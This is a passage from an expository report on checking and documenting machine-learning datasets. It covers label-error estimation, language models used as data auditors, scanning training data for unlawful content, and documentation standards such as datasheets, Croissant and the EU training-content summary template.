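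Larson and Leach argue that this happened with RVL-CDIP, whose categories had no definitions. Their readers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8 percent of the test pages, but confident learning gave estimates of 2.0 to 6.0 percent, depending on which of 11 models supplied the probabilities. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the 11, produced the lowest estimate and caught only 10.5 percent of the bad labels, probably because it had learned the annotators' habits best.

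Between 40 and 57 percent of the pages that confident learning flagged had a wrong or doubtful label, compared with one in eight or nine pages picked at random. A team can use the flags to decide which labels to fix first, but it needs a random sample to estimate how many are wrong.

### Language models as auditors

A language model can read far more than a person and doesn't need a list of phrases to search for. *DCA-Bench* tests how well models find faults in datasets, using 221 faults that people had reported on eight data-sharing platforms. The model gets the files as they were before anyone fixed them, usually mixed with files that have no known fault, and has to describe the fault and point to the evidence. In one case, a dataset's description lists 194 stories but the file contains 190. Another model grades the answers, and in a trial on 92 of them, its grades matched those of human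 graders 98 percent of the time.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 30 percent of the faults without help, and GPT-4o found 20 percent. With a hint that described the fault, named the files and gave some of the context, the best score was 78 percent. The models were evidently much better at confirming a suspected fault than at finding one unprompted. All of them date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models would probably do better. The score depends on finding the reported fault, so it provides little information about false alarms, and a model gets no credit for a real fault that nobody had reported.

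In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) corrupted 42 percent of 40,001 examples that teach a model to call software tools, for example by deleting a required value, naming the wrong tool or swapping in a different user request. Seven recent language models then had to choose or repair up to 16,000 examples without being told which ones were corrupted. They could not read the examples one by one, so they had to write code and direct a smaller model to do the work. After each attempt, the test software trained a small model on the chosen data and reported its score.

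| Training data | Score on the main test | Score on a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corrupted pool | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Chosen by language models (range of seven averages) | 80.8–82.0 | 57.3–59.4 |
| Sample from the pool before corruption | 81.7 | 60.2 |

The language models recovered nearly all of the loss on the main test, but they usually needed about ten rounds of training to do it. Their first attempts averaged 73.2, less than three points above the random sample, though GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 79.8. First-attempt scores are more relevant to someone checking data before training on it, but some of the other models may have used the first round only to get a baseline. Yuan and colleagues scored the trained model, not the share of errors found, so a language model could do well by avoiding suspicious examples without knowing what was wrong with them.

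Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, used language models to clean a web corpus of 672 billion tokens. One model read 100 sampled documents and listed their faults, a second wrote cleaning instructions, a third applied them to 500 documents, and a fourth scored 50 of the results. They ran this loop 30 times for each of eight categories of text, then cleaned the whole corpus with the best instructions, reducing it to 504 billion tokens. A model trained on the cleaned text scored an average of 3.96 points higher across 18 benchmarks than one trained on the raw text.

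### When the checker shares the data's blind spots

If one model judges the data that trains another, both may make the same mistakes. In Gopinath and colleagues' 2026 interviews with practitioners, an engineer who works on road scans described a process that carries this risk. The team trains a first model on its labelled scans, runs the model over all of them and looks for sequences where the predictions are far from the labels. The team treats those labels as probably wrong and redoes them before the next round.

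This finds more errors than any human reviewer could. But the first model learned from the same annotators, so it doesn't flag mistakes they make consistently, and those mistakes carry over into the new labels used for the next round of training. Confident learning has the same weakness, and running the loop more often doesn't remove it. Another participant feared "an infinite loop of models training on their own data", in which the data is no longer checked against the world.

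A test that doesn't depend on the judging model can show whether the model's ratings are reliable. In experiments by Mi and colleagues, instructions that the judging model rated highly led to benchmark scores 2.93 points higher than those it rated lower. That supports using a model to judge ordinary web clutter in English, but not faults the benchmarks don't measure. For a low-resource language without a good test, a speaker of the language has to read a random sample that includes items the model approved.

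### Scanning for personal and unlawful content

The sampling table doesn't help much with content that the team can't accept in any amount, because a large corpus can contain thousands of bad items even if a sample of 10,000 has none. Teams look for personal data by running detection software and also reading documents, since the software misses a good deal. Larson and Leach replaced the sensitive details they found in RVL-CDIP with invented ones, and a classifier's predictions on 445 resumes did not change. Removing personal data may therefore have little effect on a model's performance when the task doesn't depend on that data.

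Amazon's 2025 scan compared hashes with those of known child abuse images and led to more reports than Bloomberg first described. That year, Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million reports about material in training datasets to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. NCMEC counted about 12,000 other reports concerning training data that year.

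Amazon's scan kept child sexual abuse material out of training but did not help anyone find the children or the offenders. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's full story, Amazon said the data came from outside sources and that it lacked details investigators could use. An NCMEC official called the reports "inactionable" and said other companies had provided enough detail for the police to follow up. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC about the lack of detail when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

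The number of reports is also a poor guide to how much abuse material the data held. Amazon had set a loose matching threshold to miss as little as possible, and it acknowledged a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC learned this only shortly before the story came out, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon's reports contained neither the suspected file nor its hash, so NCMEC could not sort the real matches from the false ones. A loose threshold is reasonable for filtering training data, where a false match removes only one image, but it is a bad way to generate reports for police.

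The collector has to store the web address, date and hash of each item at the start, while they are still available. LAION-5B had faults, but it was a list of web addresses, so anyone who found an illegal image through it also knew where the image came from.

### Deciding what to accept

Teams should set the standard for each subset before reading it, because it is easy to lower the standard for data that someone has already paid for. Suppose a team wants at least 80 percent of a subset to be usable. It could read 100 items, accept the subset if 90 or more are usable, reject or clean it if 70 or fewer are, and read another 300 if the number falls in between. If exactly 80 percent of the subset were usable, the team would have less than a 2 percent chance of accepting, rejecting or cleaning it after the first 100 items.

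The right standard depends on what the data is for. Some of Gopinath and colleagues' participants set different thresholds for training and validation data, and an engineer said that for machine-made training labels it is enough for most to be good. Errors are less tolerable in a test set because they distort every later comparison. For a rare language, the number of good items may matter more than their share of the corpus, provided that someone can pick them out.

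### What the checks cost and save

For a corpus with 50 subsets, a first look at 20 documents from each means reading 1,000 documents, which takes about four working days at two minutes each. The team can then read 100 documents from each of the doubtful subsets. The check takes much more work if the text is in languages that nobody on the team can read, or if the defects are rare.

The savings are harder to estimate. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, corrupting 42 percent of the examples lowered the small model's score by 11 points, but few real datasets have errors in so many of their examples. Hopkins and colleagues used their dashboard to plan and monitor the collection of motion-sensor data for recognising how people hold a phone while texting. Models trained on this data worked better across groups of people than models trained on a less varied set of similar size, which is evidence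 that early attention to data can improve a model.

No study seems to have measured whether early checks make teams less likely to abandon a dataset. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees blamed many of their failures on neglected data work, but they were looking back at their own projects, and the study had no comparison group of teams that had checked their data. A proper test would follow many projects from the start and record who checked what, when they checked it, and which datasets they abandoned.

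Such a study might even find that teams that check early drop more datasets, because they discover faults that others never notice. That would be a good result if they dropped them after an afternoon of reading instead of four months of work. The useful measure is how much work a team puts into a dataset before abandoning it.

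## Documenting a dataset for the people who will use it

A team that has checked a dataset can save later users the same work by writing down what it found. Researchers have proposed several standard forms for such notes, and conferences, hosting sites and the European Union now ask for some of them.

### The main formats

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) takes its idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a specification sheet. The maker of a dataset writes prose answers to questions in seven areas, listed in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021): motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing (with cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance.

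Bender and Friedman also proposed data statements in 2018. These document language data and focus on people: who wrote or spoke the text, in what dialect and setting, and who labelled it. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) gives the example that a model trained on speech recorded in Australia may be less accurate for users in the United States.

Holland and colleagues' nutrition labels, from the same year, put a few standard facts in a panel like the one on food packaging, so that people can compare datasets quickly. Data cards, which Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson proposed in 2022, are longer summaries for readers with different levels of technical knowledge. Hugging Face's template for dataset cards has sections on the dataset's description, structure, creation, considerations for use and additional information such as the licence.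 Dataset makers can list known defects under the subheading "Other Known Limitations".

Croissant, introduced in 2024, is a format for software to read. According to Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Baker*, a Croissant file has four parts:

- general facts, such as the name, licence and creators;
- a list of the files, with their locations and formats;
- the structure of the records, with the name and type of each field;
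- details for machine learning, such as which items are for training and which for testing.

An extension adds "responsible AI" fields, in which makers describe how they collected and labelled the data and what its limits are. Because the format is fixed, a program can load the data without custom code and check that it still matches its description. When Al Attrach and colleagues removed a file or renamed a column, the checking software detected the change. A similar check might have warned the medical robotics team whose collaborators changed the layout of the records.

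Few of these fields concern errors. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) looked through the existing checklists for *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* and found none aimed at quality management as a whole.

### What a useful entry looks like

Suppose a team releases an invented corpus called ValleyWeb, with text in 41 languages. The entry for its Ladin file might read:

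> These are the known faults in version 1.2, dated 14 March 2026. Software assigned the language labels. A Ladin speaker read 100 lines drawn at random from the 600,000 in this file. Of these, 22 were Ladin, 51 were Friulian or Romansh, and 27 were menus or web addresses. This file needs further filtering before it is used for training. Nobody has checked the other 40 languages.

A reader can work out from the sample that between about 14 and 30 percent of the file, or 84,000 to 180,000 lines, is Ladin. A team that needs 50,000 lines and can pay a speaker might go ahead, while a team that wanted a ready-made corpus can rule the file out after a minute's reading. The last sentence matters as much as the counts, because without it a reader might assume that the other languages are clean.

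Real entries are often vaguer. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) quotes a typical warning from a Hugging Face card: "errors, omissions and inconsistencies are expected". This warning applies to nearly every large corpus, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use this one.

### How often makers fill in the forms

Researchers cite the datasheets paper much more often than they write datasheets. *Healthsheet* (2022), which adapts the format to medical data, counted 574 citations of the paper and reported that only a few of the citing works had produced a datasheet.

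Yang and colleagues examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face on 16 March 2023. About 42 percent had no card, 27 percent had an empty one, and 7,433 datasets, or 31 percent, had a card with some text. These accounted for 95 percent of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0 percent of the cards had text in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9 percent of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The 7.9 percent excludes datasets without a card, so the share of all undownloaded datasets with a complete card must be lower.

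"Complete" overstates what was measured, since the researchers' software only checked that each section's title was present and followed by some text. In the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up 2.1 percent of the text, while description and structure together made up about 70 percent. The link with popularity could run either way, since people may prefer documented datasets, or makers may write better cards once a dataset has users.

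No newer count of the whole site appears to exist, and Hugging Face now hosts more than twenty times as many datasets. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which describes a tool for writing cards automatically, again found that popular datasets had more complete cards, though the link was weaker than for models. Cards for datasets labelled by crowdworkers tended to be less complete, with a correlation of −0.38. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated a list of components for each of about 98,000 models on Hugging Face and found that only 39 percent of the lists had any information about datasets. The share was 65 percent for models linked to a research paper and 35 percent for the rest.

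Papers that introduce datasets contain more detail. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) compared 602 of them, mostly about popular Hugging Face datasets, with the 30 fields of Croissant's current version. The average paper had the information for 19.2 fields, or 64 percent. Over 99 percent gave a name, a description and the creators, and over 90 percent mentioned some limitation. Less than a quarter reported when the data was collected, and a similarly small share described what was missing from it. The team working on Indian criminal justice lost some of its data because collection dates were missing. These shares are approximate because a language model extracted the information and people checked it for only 102 of the papers.

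Two studies looked at quality control. In one, Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human labelling or checking. They judged that most of these managed quality well, but that 30 percent were subpar. Dataset makers often measured agreement between annotators without interpreting the result, and estimated error rates from samples that were too small. The researchers relied only on the papers, so some of the 30 percent may have done careful work without describing it.

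Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, examined 135 image and text datasets, the newest from September 2022, whose makers had presented them as more diverse than others. Only 56.3 percent came with details of quality control, and 36.8 percent with details about the annotators' work, such as training or attention checks. About three-quarters came with no discussion of the drawbacks of the collection method. One likely reason is lack of space, because only 40 of the 135 papers were mainly about a dataset, while the others also introduced a model, a task or an algorithm.

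### What developers disclose from one language model to the next

For most language models, the developer's technical report is the main source of information about the training corpus. In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) tested whether developers keep disclosing what they disclosed before. They examined 41 releases from 17 families of models whose trained parameters anyone can download. For 14 of the releases, the developers also published most of the training code and data, or enough information to reproduce the work.

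The two researchers scored each release on 24 yes-or-no indicators from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers. Fifteen concern how the developer acquired and processed its data, and properties of the corpus such as its size and mix of languages. The others concern computing power, training methods, dependence on other models and overlap with test data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 collected evidence and proposed scores, and both researchers checked every score. A release earned credit for information in an older report only if its developer said that the information still applied.

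The average score was 8.9 out of 24. Releases that offered little beyond the parameters averaged 5.2, and the more open ones averaged 16.1, partly because publishing data and code earns points in itself. Of the 41 releases, 37 met the indicator for corpus size, but only three met the indicator for the mix of subjects and two met the indicator for the mix of languages. None reported the overlap with test data fully enough to earn credit.

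Islam and Zaman then compared each release with the next in the same family, which gave 24 comparisons in ten families. The score fell in 11 of them, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Developers lost credit for an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times. DeepSeek's first three releases scored 6 each, and its latest scored 3. The score for Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6 and then recovered to 8. The report on Llama 1 listed each data source and the proportion sampled from it, and no later Llama report did so. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three indicators and lost three others.

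These changes are small. The 24 comparisons cover 576 pairs of indicators, so the 38 losses amount to less than 7 percent. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time. The study offers good evidence that developers don't reliably carry information forward, but weak evidence that disclosure is getting worse. It also left out models that people can use only through a company's service, such as Claude and the GPT series. A lost indicator means that readers can't tell whether the old description still holds, not that the developer withdrew a document. If an auditor found a fault in one of Llama 1's named sources, users of Llama 3.1 couldn't find out from its report how much of that source their model had learned from.

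### What the law and conferences require

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

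The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

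*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the three sections of the summary template. Developers first identify themselves and the model, then list their data sources by type: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data, and synthetic or other data. The last section, on processing, covers only how the developer respected limits on mining copyrighted text and removed illegal content. It does not cover wrong-language text, false labels, duplicates or measured error rates, so a developer could complete the whole form accurately even if half the corpus were unusable. The omission makes sense because the summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights.

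In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and found five, one of which they included only because it looked like the template. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five on up to 242 points, and the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency. A Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model, which may not have been meant as the official summary, scored 33 percent. In response to the template's question about public datasets, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. They searched more than six months before the Commission could fine anyone, so the count is probably out of date.

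The EU's AI Act sets standards for the quality of training data in "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

NeurIPS requires a machine-readable description with each new dataset. Since 2025 this has been a Croissant file, and for 2026 the conference added a minimal set of responsible-AI fields. Makers can fill these in with an online form, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, which has space for tasks the dataset was not designed for and conditions in which they expect it to fail. A maker who has found garbled text in the dataset could describe it there.

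The conference also provides a validator, which, according to Vanschoren and colleagues, checks that files are complete and correctly formatted. That check is useful, since NeurIPS reported that 11.9 percent of initial submissions in 2025 lacked a licence and 4.9 percent lacked a description. But a validator can't check whether a statement is true, so a file with its fields filled in can pass even if half the labels in the dataset are wrong.

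### Does documentation prevent waste?

Nobody appears to have compared how much time teams lose with and without documentation. The nearest thing to an experiment is work by Boyd (2021), which *Right the docs* (2023) summarises. Boyd found that datasheets helped machine-learning practitioners reflect on the ethics of problematic datasets. This supports the idea that a written warning changes what people notice, but it does not show that datasheets would also help them catch garbled text or mismatched labels, or drop a bad dataset sooner.

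There is better evidence that rules change what dataset makers write. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 4,041 papers in two journals that describe scientific datasets. They compared the results with 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS, whose organisers encouraged authors to attach a datasheet or something similar.

| Information given | Two data journals, 2015–2023 | NeurIPS datasets track, 2021–2023 |
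|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the data is good for | 8% | 65% |
| Plans for maintenance | 0.4% | 54% |
| Social concerns, for data about people | 12% | 58% |
| Who collected the data | 4% | 3% |
| Who labelled the data | 4% | 2% |

This is not a before-and-after comparison, and machine-learning researchers may have different habits from biologists or climate scientists. But the journals' papers support the same conclusion. Nearly all contained the information that the journals' instructions explicitly asked for, such as how the authors had collected the data. The last two rows show that encouragement has limits, since the recommended formats include questions about annotators and most NeurIPS authors skipped them.

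A written warning is also useless if nobody reads it. In the Rwandan project on patients' messages, nobody had read the field that recorded the overlap between training and test data. For a datasheet to prevent waste, the maker must know about the fault and write it down, and the user must read the warning and act on it. If each step happens half the time, the warning works in one case in sixteen. A rule that made every maker write down the faults they knew about would raise that to one in eight.

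However, the aquaculture team's note of a lunch break did save much of a dataset. The people who wrote the note also needed it, so they knew it existed and could interpret it. Documentation probably helps most reliably in that situation, but whether it helps strangers who download a dataset years later is much less certain.

### Objections and possible remedies

Documentation takes effort, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed datasheets. Al Attrach and colleagues estimate that writing a Croissant file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes per dataset. That is a lot to add to a dataset somebody uploaded in an afternoon, though little for one that took a year to build. People created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025, according to Arda and colleagues. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues point to a "documentation debt" of older datasets that people still use without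 adequate notes. Documenting those datasets now means finding out what happened years ago, which takes much longer than writing it down.

Software can do part of this work. Al Attrach and colleagues' tool reads a dataset's files and writes the structural part of a Croissant file. It took about half a minute on hospital records stored in 366 files, and for 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025 it agreed with the existing Croissant files on 97.9 percent of comparable field types. It doesn't upload anything, which matters for medical data. But the files don't contain everything a user needs to know. The tool can record that a column holds dates, but not that a clerk entered the date they typed the record instead of the date of treatment.

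Language models can also extract a dataset's description from its paper. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems on this task, and the best was Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass. Four designs that split the task into steps did worse than a single pass with the same model. All the systems were least reliable on the long answers about collection, labelling and limitations, where the relevant facts are scattered through the paper. Even a perfect system would have left many fields blank, because the papers that people had checked lacked the information for 36 percent of the responsible-AI entries.

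Another objection is that documentation goes out of date. None of the 50 OpenML and UCI datasets that Rondina and colleagues examined had been updated since the start of 2021. A page that nobody edits can't list faults that users find later, even if the dataset itself is fixed and may not need updating. Gebru and colleagues advise dataset makers to publish a new datasheet with each new version. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues suggest that journals let authors revise data papers, as some already do for software papers.

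Forms are also easy to fill with empty answers, such as Microsoft's line about following the law. Asking makers how many items somebody read and how many were bad would leave less room for vague wording. The numbers would also be easy to check. A reviewer who doubted that 95 percent of a corpus was in the right language could read twenty lines, and if the claim were true, would very rarely find more than four in the wrong language.

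Makers can't document faults they don't know about, whatever form they fill in. CCAligned's builders had judged whole documents and would have reported high precision in good faith. The best remedy is to check the data, as the previous section describes, but notes made during collection also help because they preserve facts that may turn out to matter only later. As Huang and Lam explain, a scraper can automatically log every failure and the time of each request, but it can't record why its author made a choice.

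Suppose a shop's page has no price in the usual place, and the script takes the number next to it instead. A reader of the code can see this substitution but not why the author thought the two numbers meant the same thing, so the author has to write down the reason that day. A user who finds a year later that some prices are per bottle and others per case would then know to check this substitution.

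Users will find faults that the makers missed, and the documentation can include them if its error list stays open after release. The speaker who read 100 Lombard lines from each of several corpora could then add the error counts to the pages where the next team will download the files.
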